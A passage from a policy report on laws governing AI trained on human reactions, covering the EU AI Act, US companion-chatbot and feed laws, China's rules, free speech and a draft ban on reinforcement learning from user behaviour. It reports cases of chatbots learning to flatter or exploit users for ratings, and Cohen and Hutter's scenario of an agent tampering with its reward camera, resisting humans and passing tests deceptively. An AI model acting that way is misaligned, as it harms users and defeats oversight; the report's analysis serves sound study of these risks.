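The Commission doesn't insist on a trial. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses to encourage dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider has not taken appropriate precautions and some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack. An authority could run the trained model on realistic conversations, show that it gives such advice, and compare its answers with those of the earlier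 version. This would be much cheaper than measuring what happened to users. The method works best when the advice is obviously dangerous, and less well for flattery or for a feed in which every post is harmless by itself.

A case can fail if the harm had causes outside the system. The Commission says that a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of events in their life. Companies that make companion apps would use this argument after a user's suicide, and it will sometimes be true. The Commission also says that a system's opacity may affect whether the system is found to have caused the harm, but it doesn't say which side this would favour. If it favoured providers, they would have a reason not to find out what their systems had learned.

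### Testing high-risk systems on people

Articles 60 and 61 deal with the other complaint, about experiments. They apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Such a system must normally meet detailed requirements before it goes on the market. Article 60 lets its developer test it on people in real conditions before then. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, the conditions include the following:

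- The developer submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. Silence for 30 days may count as approval.
- The developer registers the test in an EU database, usually in a part that the public can't see.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- People whose age or disability makes them vulnerable receive appropriate protection.
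- Qualified staff oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The authority can inspect the test without notice. The developer must report serious incidents, and it is liable for any damage.

Article 61 of the Act, *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), requires participants' freely given consent before a test begins. The developer must first explain the test's nature, objectives, conditions and expected duration, and any inconvenience it may cause. It must also provide the test's identification number and a contact, record the consent with a date, and give the participant a copy, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can have their personal data deleted. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier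 uses of the data unlawful, so the developer probably wouldn't have to retrain a model that had already learned from that data.

These protections are stronger than those the Zurich ethics committee could offer, because the approving authority is a public body whose decision binds the developer. Their weakness is that a test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, so an understaffed office might approve a test without reading the plan.

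A short trial with a fixed learning rule, like Oralytics, could meet most of the conditions. The definitions accompanying the European Union's *Article 60a* require the plan to describe the test's objectives, methods, monitoring, population and duration, and a developer could include a learning rule and a reward in that description. A feed that explores for as long as the product exists would exceed the time limit. It would also have trouble with reversibility, because a company can't undo what somebody has read in the way it can overturn an automated rejection of a job applicant.

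Feeds don't have to meet these conditions, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. General chatbots, companion apps and code editors are normally outside the high-risk list too. Their makers can run A/B tests or train on users' reactions without a testing plan or consent under Article 61, although data-protection law and the ban on manipulation still apply. But a tutoring program that learns which exercises suit each pupil would probably be high-risk if schools used it to assess learning. Article 60 would then require an approved plan and consent before a classroom trial.

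Even for high-risk products, Article 60 covers only testing before they go on the market, so a later A/B test isn't automatically a regulated experiment.

The Act separately exempts AI systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for science, which the Commission says allows studies of how people respond to deceptive AI. The Zurich team might have claimed this exemption for the model it trained on successful Reddit comments, but less easily for general-purpose language models built by others. Maryland's law is roughly the reverse, since it covers scientific research but can miss product tests. The Commission still expects researchers to follow recognised ethical standards, which for exempt studies come from outside the Act.

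### The high-risk class that Parliament wanted

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list of high-risk systems. The final text, which Parliament negotiated with the member states' governments, doesn't include them. It does list systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a feed optimized for clicks isn't intended for that purpose, even if it shifts political views.

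Parliament's addition would have required the largest platforms to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight for their feeds. This would have made proof easier, because an authority could have asked for documents the company already had to keep. It would not necessarily have required consent for ordinary tests on feeds already running. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require large platforms to assess some risks from their recommenders.

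### Too narrow and too vague

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned only subliminal techniques. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen and a 2022 paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, criticised the ban as too narrow. Parliament's amendments later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. This closed the most obvious gap, because people can see when a chatbot flatters them, so the flattery isn't subliminal.

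The criticism still applies to the harm condition. Making a million people slightly more anxious, or wasting an hour of each person's day, may not count as significant harm to any of them. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must always be significant. Rewarding a model for how people respond can easily cause small harms to a very large number of people, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the average reward.

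A company that wants to obey the ban may not be able to tell what is illegal. The Act doesn't define vulnerability, significant harm, or subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission interprets all of these terms but says that each case needs its own assessment. A cautious company might drop a useful mental-health chatbot because it can't predict how an authority would judge it. Others might take the risk because they expect a violation to be hard to prove.

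A newer prohibition in the same article is easier to follow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The provider of a system not intended for this purpose breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the law's introduction include data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. An inspector can enter a prompt and see whether the forbidden image appears.

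Regulators could use a similar test for manipulative replies if they know which kinds of users trigger them. The test would give companies a clearer target, but the judgement would still be difficult because the harm from a manipulative reply depends on how the person reacts, while an image can be illegal regardless of what the viewer does next.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines have been available in all EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine for a company that breaches Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual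 turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Which authority investigates depends on the product. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It also oversees AI systems built into very large platforms, which would include their feeds. National authorities handle most other systems, such as a small companion app that runs on another company's model.

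Anyone can file a complaint, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a separate tool for whistleblowers. Insiders may be especially useful in manipulation cases, because outsiders rarely see the reward or the training data.

The AI Office can demand technical documents and run its own evaluations of general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation as one of several large-scale risks, so the office can ask about it without first proving that it harmed a particular user. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Some concerned the safety, security and monitoring of models, and others went to more than thirty companies about copyright and summaries of training data. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*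 (Uuk, 2026).

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay makes Article 60 less important for now, since developers have little need for a special testing procedure until the requirements apply. The Omnibus also lets member states permit similar tests of AI in certain regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the new testing provisions to 2 August 2026. These provisions don't cover feeds or companion chatbots.

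The bans on intimate images and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under the older ban on manipulation.

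## Laws against designing for engagement and dependence

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is likely, so it doesn't cover a product that merely keeps people talking or scrolling for longer than they would like. Other laws directly restrict designing products for this purpose, however a company trains its software. Most are American, and most protect only minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, with separate columns for limits on optimising engagement and limits on training.

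In these laws, "reward" usually means something the user gets, such as a badge or a compliment, rather than the score a chatbot is trained to increase. A legislature can therefore ban badges and still allow a company to train its chatbot on how long people stay.

### Companion chatbots in Washington, Oregon and California

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026, covers companion chatbots. Its definition includes any human-like system "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", so a general chatbot with memory may qualify. An operator that knows a user is under 18, or aims its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". These are techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user.

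The law gives eight examples, including feigning loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, imitating a romance, encouraging secrecy from parents, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, and giving excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

None of the examples mentions training, so the law would affect a reward built from ratings only through the behavior it produces. If a company trained on heart reactions, as Meta did, and the model began to praise teenagers effusively, the company could argue that nobody designed the praise to foster attachment. The general clause could still apply, because it covers techniques that cause a relationship to continue, and the eight examples only illustrate it. Feigned guilt is easier to prove, since a tester can pose as a fifteen-year-old, say goodbye and read the reply. But the law requires only reasonable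 measures, and standard tests can miss harmful behavior, as they did with the simulated chatbot that exploited 2% of its users.

Oregon's law comes closer to naming a goal. *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to take reasonable measures against giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with the companion. If a company rewards its model for longer sessions, the reward formula would be good evidence of that purpose. The law's wording would fit less well if the company rewarded the model when users seldom ask for a different reply, although at Chai that reward improved retention more than rewarding conversation length did.

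California considered a broader rule and dropped it. California State Assembly's *SB 243*, a committee analysis from July 2025, describes a bill that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The bill would have protected users of every age. "Response rates" almost exactly describes Chai's simplest reward model, which predicted whether the user would answer. Two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom approved that October, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no engagement clause. It requires a protocol for conversations about suicide, and a notice every three hours telling known minors to take a break and reminding them that the chatbot isn't human.

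In September 2026 Newsom signed a stricter law for minors, Senate Bill 1119. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from giving flattery out of proportion to the context, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. As summarised there, the flattery rule doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so it fits behaviour that a model learned by itself better than Washington's rule does.

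By default, the chatbot must also limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. If training rewards the number of minutes $m$ that a child spends each day, the limit changes the reward to $\min(m,120)$. Training then gives no reward for keeping a heavy user for a third hour, but it still rewards increasing another child's use from twenty minutes to two hours.

Adam's Law also restricts what operators do with a child's personal information. They may use it to provide or maintain the service she asked for, to protect safety and security, and to meet legal obligations. A company would have a weak case that it needs her ratings to maintain the service, because it can train a chatbot on paid raters' judgements instead.

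### Feeds for minors

California's Senate Bill 976, from 2024, requires a parent's consent before a minor receives an "addictive feed". Project DISCO's *Case Note* describes the law as covering services that generate content from information provided by or associated with the user. The test therefore depends on the data used for ranking, not the goal of the training. A single list of videos chosen to maximise viewing time and shown to everybody would probably fall outside the law. A feed that adapts to each pupil and is rewarded according to the pupil's test scores could fall under it unless an exception applied.

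Assembly Bill 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, goes further for children under 16 by barring certain platforms from offering them addictive features such as autoplay and feeds of recommended content. The ban would stop these feeds from learning live from those children's reactions, whatever reward they are trained on, because the children would never receive them. A New York law that lets parents block suggested posts is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

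### Senator Markey's limits on training

The Youth AI Privacy Act, a federal bill by Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, would restrict training itself. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), a company that knows a chatbot's user is under 18 may not use the user's personal data "for the purpose of training a covered algorithm". The definition of a covered algorithm includes any machine learning, so it would include the small model that Chai trained to choose among drafts. Personal data includes a thumbs-up linked to a fifteen-year-old's account and a record of how long she stayed.

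A separate clause covers everything a minor gives the chatbot, whether or not it identifies her, so removing her name from a chat wouldn't make it available for training. The clause permits only three uses: answering her, finding risks of harm, and addressing those risks. The third use might let a company train a model to stop flattering teenagers. Anonymous totals of minutes or sessions might fall outside both clauses, since they are neither personal data nor something the user typed.

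The bill also bans, for minors, "any reward or incentive based on the frequency of use, time spent, or activity". Read literally, this could cover a training reward based on minutes of use, but a court would more likely take it to mean prizes for the user, because the phrase appears in a list of product features, next to badges and push alerts.

By default, the chatbot's memory of what a minor had told it would also be limited to the current session, which ends after 12 hours without a message from the minor or after three days in total. Parents could extend the session to up to 30 days. This limit would leave the chatbot with less information for tailoring flattery to one person, but minors would still encounter whatever behavior the model had learned from adults' ratings.

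In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Daly (2026) objects that the bill would lead to more data collection. The substitute expressly doesn't require companies to collect or verify users' ages. But it treats a company as knowing that someone is a minor if the circumstances imply it, which gives a cautious company a reason to check everyone's age.

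A Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August 2026. The committee removed parents' right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it.

### Who can sue and who sees the reward

| | When it applies | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | The attorney general, and people with an injury to their business or property |
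| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Anyone with an actual injury, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors, and for some duties a child who suffers actual harm |
| California SB 976 | Most of it now, while a lawsuit continues | The attorney general |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Not law | The FTC and state attorneys general |

Washington's limit on private suits comes from the state's general consumer law. Under that limit, a family could more easily recover money a child spent on a chatbot than damages for distress.

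None of these measures requires a regulator to look at the reward. Adam's Law comes closest, because it requires operators to assess risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot and to pay for an independent audit every two years. The first audits are due by January 2029. California Legislature's *SB 1119*, in a pre-enactment version, defines the audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed for compliance. An auditor could reasonably ask for the reward formula under this definition, but might also accept a test of the filters. Children and parents can sue over breaches of other duties, but not over a missing audit or risk assessment. A lawsuit over flattery could still reveal the formula, because American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents.

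### China and the European Union

China restricts addictive design for users of every age. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending and require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The ban could cover a feed that learned to make people compulsive even if no engineer intended it. Platforms able to influence public opinion must file their algorithms, with a self-assessment, with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must also give inspectors technical and data support, so the regulator can ask for the reward used to train an algorithm. Outsiders see little of how it uses this power, and the maximum fine under the rules themselves is 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform.

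Separate rules for AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026. The regulator's draft of December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to create dependence, control users' minds or replace social contact. A company that rewards its model for thumbs-up could say that it had no such goal, even if training produced dependence. The draft also required companies to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. This requirement would affect such a company more, because a rating is of little use without the conversation it refers to.

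The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including to mental well-being. The European Commission can demand that companies explain how their recommenders work and how they test them. In October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok about the parameters of their recommenders and about addictive behaviour. This comes much closer than anything in the American laws to asking what the recommenders are rewarded for.

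An early case concerned TikTok Lite, which gave users points for watching videos. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that the main app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender breached the act. The company can contest such a finding before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

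The planned Digital Fairness Act would address addictive design through consumer law, which also covers smaller companies. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law, so the act was not law in December 2026.

### Free speech

In the United States, companies argue that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to stop Senate Bill 976 on this ground. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected most of the challenge in September 2025. Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings* reports that the court upheld the feed restrictions and rejected the claim that the term "addictive feed" was too vague. According to JURIST's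 *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025), a requirement that minors' accounts be private by default also passed intermediate scrutiny, a constitutional test of moderate strictness.

The court did block one provision, which would have hidden the number of likes from minors, because it depended on the content of what platforms displayed, according to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*. NetChoice responded that the law still gives the government "more power over how legal speech is shared online". The court decided only whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit, so the constitutional question remains open. In March 2026 the same court let parts of another California law on services for children take effect, and repeated that anyone challenging a whole law at once must clear "a high bar",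 as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) reports.

How much First Amendment protection a feed gets may depend on what its algorithm is rewarded for. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a platform's own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A feed trained only on clicks is close to that description, and its reward formula would be evidence against a company's claim that the feed expresses a view.

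The law on chatbots is less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, Washington's rule against excessive praise will be more vulnerable than Markey's limits on training, because Washington's rule depends on what the chatbot tells people. Markey's limits concern the use of data, though the Supreme Court has sometimes treated restrictions on using data as limits on speech too.

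### Engagement and usefulness

People also use a product more when it is good. Meta made this point against California's feed law when it told CBS News that a "tailored experience" was part of what makes Facebook and Instagram valuable to teenagers. The time people spend on a product therefore doesn't show by itself whether it is helping or manipulating them. Two teenagers may each spend an hour with a chatbot, one because she is doing her maths homework and the other because it pleaded with him to stay.

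Washington's law avoids part of this difficulty, because a chatbot shouldn't plead with someone who wants to leave, however useful the conversation was. For feeds, a regulator could compare what people click on with what they say they want, as the audit of Twitter's ranking did. Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence, especially from thirteen-year-olds, but a large gap between those preferences and clicks would give the regulator grounds to ask how the company trains its feed.

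Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, objected that the bill's definitions were vague and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. This is fair criticism of a word like "excessive", but if the law precisely listed forbidden phrases, training could produce a substitute that isn't on the list, as happened with the simulated booking chatbot. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, by an advocate of stricter rules, argued that the law has to change companies' incentives. It also asked legislators to extend protection from manipulative engagement techniques to adults, but they didn't.

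TechNet wants legislators to enforce existing laws before they pass new ones. Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 gives this position some support. The states sued the company in 2023, long before the newest laws, for deliberately designing features that addict children. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to CBS News, though Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* puts the maximum at $17.1 billion. But the case took three years and ended without a judgment establishing which designs are illegal for other companies.

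The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, DC, argues against applying social-media rules to chatbots. A company that funds its feed with advertising earns more with every extra minute of use, whereas a chatbot with a flat subscription uses more of its maker's computing power with every extra message. That weakens the maker's incentive to prolong conversations, but not its incentive to make people attached enough to renew. ITIF's objection applies more to time limits and bans on push alerts, which come from the debate about feeds and may be a poor fit for a chatbot that a student uses for homework. It applies less to the rules on feigned loneliness and excessive praise, because those address things that feeds can't do.

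## Proposals for a ban by training method, and researchers' objections

None of the American laws on engagement and dependence stops a company from rewarding software for adults' reactions. A ban on the training method would prohibit this regardless of what the software had learned or whether it had hurt anyone. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a ban. The nearest proposals concern machines that might escape human control, recommender systems, or the data that companies may train on.

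### The nearest proposals

Russell told the Senate that feeds manipulate people to make them predictable, but he did not ask for limits on training methods. The urgent measures he proposed include licences for AI providers, researcher access to systems that could manipulate large numbers of people, and an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. The only bans he discusses are on weapons. He lists methods that learn human preferences, including RLHF, as one of four research directions towards AI that is safe by design.

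David Krueger, an AI researcher, co-wrote Carroll and colleagues' review of manipulation. The review warns that systems could game any training based on approval, clicks or watch time, but it recommends precaution and easier audits rather than a ban. Krueger doesn't appear to have called for a ban elsewhere.

Kasirzadeh and Evans came closer in the 2021 preprint of their study of simulated political feeds. They concluded that a media recommender built solely with RL is "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". Such a system needs a record of how its recent recommendations performed to gain anything from looking ahead. Suppose Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is likelier to click on an article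 about federal politics, so what enters the record next depends on preferences the system can't see. Recommendations can change those preferences, and the reward depends on the record. Designers can break this chain only by making the reward independent of engagement, which few platforms could afford.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's argument shows that a system could learn to tamper with users, but by their own definitions it doesn't follow that a given system will. In the published version, they urge "significant caution" in deploying RL on media platforms until commercially viable protections exist. That is close to a moratorium for one industry, but they don't ask legislators to impose it.

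In a 2022 article carried by The Decoder, the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter suggested that governments could perhaps ban artificial agents that use extensive computation to make long-term plans in environments that include people. Their reason was human survival. In their example, a box displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent's reward is whatever number a camera reads. The agent can't tell from past rewards whether they depend on the number on the box or the number in front of the camera, because the two have always been the same. A capable agent would find out by holding up a piece of paper with a different number to the camera. Once it learned that only the number in front of the camera affects its reward, it would use all the energy it could get to keep a 1 in view and protect the camera from asteroids and people.

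The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, that it loses little by experimenting, and that it could win a conflict with humanity. A much weaker system can exploit a similar gap between the reward and what the reward is meant to measure, as the simulated chatbots did by earning high ratings for bad advice.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell, turned the suggestion into a firm proposal. They want governments to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to build them. They prefer a ban to safety testing because tests probably wouldn't reveal the danger. A 2024 summary of the same title by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers might have to give a system the chance to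 escape control to learn whether it would. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen considered tricking the agent with a fake environment. He expected this to work until one agent saw through the trick and behaved well to pass the test.

This ban would not cover feeds or thumbs-up training. It would apply only to algorithms that are designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long time, and only above some level of capability. YouTube's recommender counted later rewards, but nobody thinks it is capable of taking over infrastructure. Cohen said that chatbots trained with RLHF are technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their abilities come from imitating human text.

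The argument about testing doesn't carry over well either. Standard tests missed the simulated chatbot that exploited 2% of its users, but an authority with the conversation logs could write better tests. Anyone who wants to ban training on human responses therefore needs another reason, for instance that such testing would cost too much or come too late.

Other proposals restrict data or products. In 2025 the legal scholar Martin Skladany proposed keeping data on human weaknesses out of AI training. But training can find weaknesses in a log of clicks even if nothing in the log is labeled as one. A 2023 call for a moratorium concerned using AI to obtain people's consent to research, which is a step in an experiment, not a training method. The Integrity Institute published a call for narrow legislation against "proactive content recommendation", meaning features such as infinite feeds that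 draw people into spending more and more time on a platform. Like California's ban on recommended feeds for children under 16, such a law would remove the feed no matter how engineers had trained it.

### A draft rule and eight systems

Since nobody has published a suitable text, the following rule is the author's own wording:

> Nobody may use reinforcement learning to update a system on a reward computed from the behaviour of the people its outputs reach.

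An inspector could enforce this with the training code and the reward formula, without having to measure harm. She would reach these results:

| System | Forbidden? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| News feed that learns from clicks | Yes, if it uses RL | A feed that predicts clicks by supervised learning and sorts by the predictions stays legal |
| Chatbot that learns from users' thumbs-up | Yes | Pressing the button is behaviour |
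| RLHF with paid raters | Yes, read literally | The outputs reach the raters too |
| Code completion that learns from accepted suggestions | Yes | Accepting is behaviour, however harmless the suggestion |
| Health trial that learns when to send prompts | Yes | Consent makes no difference |
| Tutoring program rewarded for pupils' later correct answers | Yes | Answering a question is behaviour |
| Model that writes ad copy and learns from clicks | Yes | A human copywriter may still study the same figures |
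| Headline test | No, if staff compare two headlines and pick one | If software moves readers to the better headline as clicks arrive, the answer is yes |

The rule would have kept OpenAI from using thumbs-up ratings as a reward for ChatGPT in April 2025. It would also have ended the Oralytics trial, which used toothbrushing as the reward, even though participants had signed up to change that habit. But it would not have covered the Michigan trial, an adaptive trial of heart-lung machines on dying babies, because survival isn't behaviour.

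The rule also permits an ordinary headline test while forbidding a learning system that probably shows fewer people the worse headline. Suppose 100,000 people read an article. An ordinary test on the first 20,000 shows 10,000 of them the weaker headline, and everyone else then gets the winner. A learning system that tries the apparently weaker headline on 5% of readers shows it to about 5,000, plus any extra readers who see it early on while the system misjudges which headline is better.

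### The loss of useful systems

At least three of the forbidden systems look worth keeping: the code editor, the health app and the tutor. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) makes a wider case for training on users' feedback, which it describes as cheap, plentiful, tied to real situations and potentially more representative than the judgements of trained annotators. Letting people give feedback may also increase their trust. The paper argues that companies use this feedback too little to improve their models, for lack of standards and guidance.

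A defender of the ban can reply that companies could still read their feedback. Staff could follow up a thumbs-down, find the fault, write a better answer and train the model on that. The ban would only stop companies from automatically turning approval into reward. This argument works well for chatbots, because a person can judge whether an answer deserved its praise. It works badly for an editor that handles 400 million requests a day, and worse for toothbrushing prompts, because no expert knows when a particular patient will respond to one.

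Exemptions would protect more of the useful systems. Cohen accepts that his ban would produce false positives, and he would relax it once researchers knew how to build planning agents safely. Russell points out that makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. Under a similar rule, the developer of a tutoring program would bring evidence of its safety to a regulator and ask for permission.

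The regulator would need criteria, and Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests some for judging RL by its application. One is how far engineers can rule out harmful actions in advance. In a power grid, engineers know from physics which actions would turn the power off and can remove them from the system's options, but the human body is much harder to model. Another is whether the system's model of its end user leaves out effects on everyone else, as it clearly does in a social network's news feed.

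Toothbrush prompts do well by both criteria, since the app has two harmless actions and hardly affects third parties. Code completion does fairly well, and a news feed does badly. Exemptions along these lines would make sense, but officials would then have to assess rewards and likely effects case by case, and avoiding that work was the main attraction of banning a method.

### Safety training

RLHF is one of the main ways companies have made chatbots safer, so banning it could make them more dangerous. Russell told the senators that without it ChatGPT would be prone to make racist remarks, advise people on how to commit suicide and help with bioweapons. He also called methods of this kind "highly porous". RLHF doesn't eliminate such answers, but it makes them rarer.

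The simplest fix is to replace "the people its outputs reach" with "the people who use it". Distinguishing users from raters makes sense because raters seldom have a stake in the answer. But companies would then be tempted to turn users into raters, perhaps by offering a free month of service for every hundred ratings. To prevent this, the law could define a rater as someone who judges only conversations she took no part in. That definition may be too strict, since it would also exclude paid raters who chat with the model themselves, and they seldom ask about their own lives.

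Even if the ban exempted raters, it would stop a company from using its users' reports of dangerous answers to penalise those answers in training. Someone who reports bad advice about her medication may have noticed an error that a rater missed. The drafters could make an exception for safety reports, much as Senator Markey's bill lets companies use minors' conversations to address risks of harm. The exception would need monitoring, because training against reported faults can favour faults that go unreported, as filtering did with the simulated booking chatbot.

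Companies also have substitutes for RLHF. Russell says that in Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers using written principles, which reduces the need for human feedback. He adds that nobody can guarantee that the model's rankings match people's. Cohen prefers systems that only imitate humans. These substitutes weaken the safety objection, but a legislature would take a risk by forcing every company to switch at once.

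### Ways round the ban

The draft rule covers any reward computed from users' behaviour, live or logged, so a company couldn't avoid it by retraining every night on the day's log. But the rule applies only to reinforcement learning, and a company can get the same result with a training method that isn't called reinforcement learning.

Suppose the company collects a week's answers, keeps those that earned a thumbs-up ($r=1$), discards the others ($r=0$), and trains the chatbot to imitate the ones it kept. Engineers would call this supervised learning. Imitation makes the kept answers more likely, so at the start of each round the average training step is proportional to

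$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

This is the formula that Cursor uses for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 or 0. If 10% of answers flatter the user, and users give a thumbs-up to 90% of flattering answers and 60% of frank ones, one round of perfectly imitating the approved answers raises the share of flattery to 14%. Each further round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, so the share reaches 86% after ten rounds.

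A company could instead train a model once to predict users' reactions, freeze it, and use its predictions as the reward. Its lawyers would argue that users' behaviour no longer supplies the reward. This evasion would remove some of the harm, because a feed's algorithm would earn no extra reward for changing a user's tastes if the model of those tastes stayed fixed. But a frozen model keeps the weaknesses in its training data. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye at the wrong moments from a model trained to predict when users would react with a heart.

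A company could also avoid the ban by training on simulated users, since they aren't people. The chatbots that learned to encourage gambling and theft had never talked to a real user. Whether such habits would work on real people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them, and a company would want them to be similar.

Finally, staff can do the learning themselves by releasing several versions, checking the viewing figures, keeping the best version and starting again. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) use the term "human-driven RL" for companies' similar strategic use of simpler algorithms. A ban on RL would leave this practice legal, even if managers got bonuses for higher viewing time.

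Supporters could define the banned practice by what it does, as any repeated procedure that changes a system to raise a measure of its users' reactions. This definition would cover imitation of the best-rated answers, frozen models, most simulated users and much of the work done by hand. It would also cover ordinary headline tests and an editor who runs more crime stories because they sell.

The better reply from supporters of a ban is that even one with gaps can do some good. Weekly retraining changes a product more slowly than retraining every two hours, and decisions by staff leave emails and minutes that a court can read. This should satisfy someone who worries mainly about speed and automation, but not someone who objects to choosing clicks as the goal, because the company would still be pursuing clicks.

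### No neutral ranking

If a feed may not learn from reactions, it needs another way to order posts. An American bill, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, would have given platforms immunity from liability if they sorted posts by date, alphabetically, at random, by average rating, or by views. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the same Berkeley centre as Cohen, argues in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation* (2022) that none of these methods is neutral.

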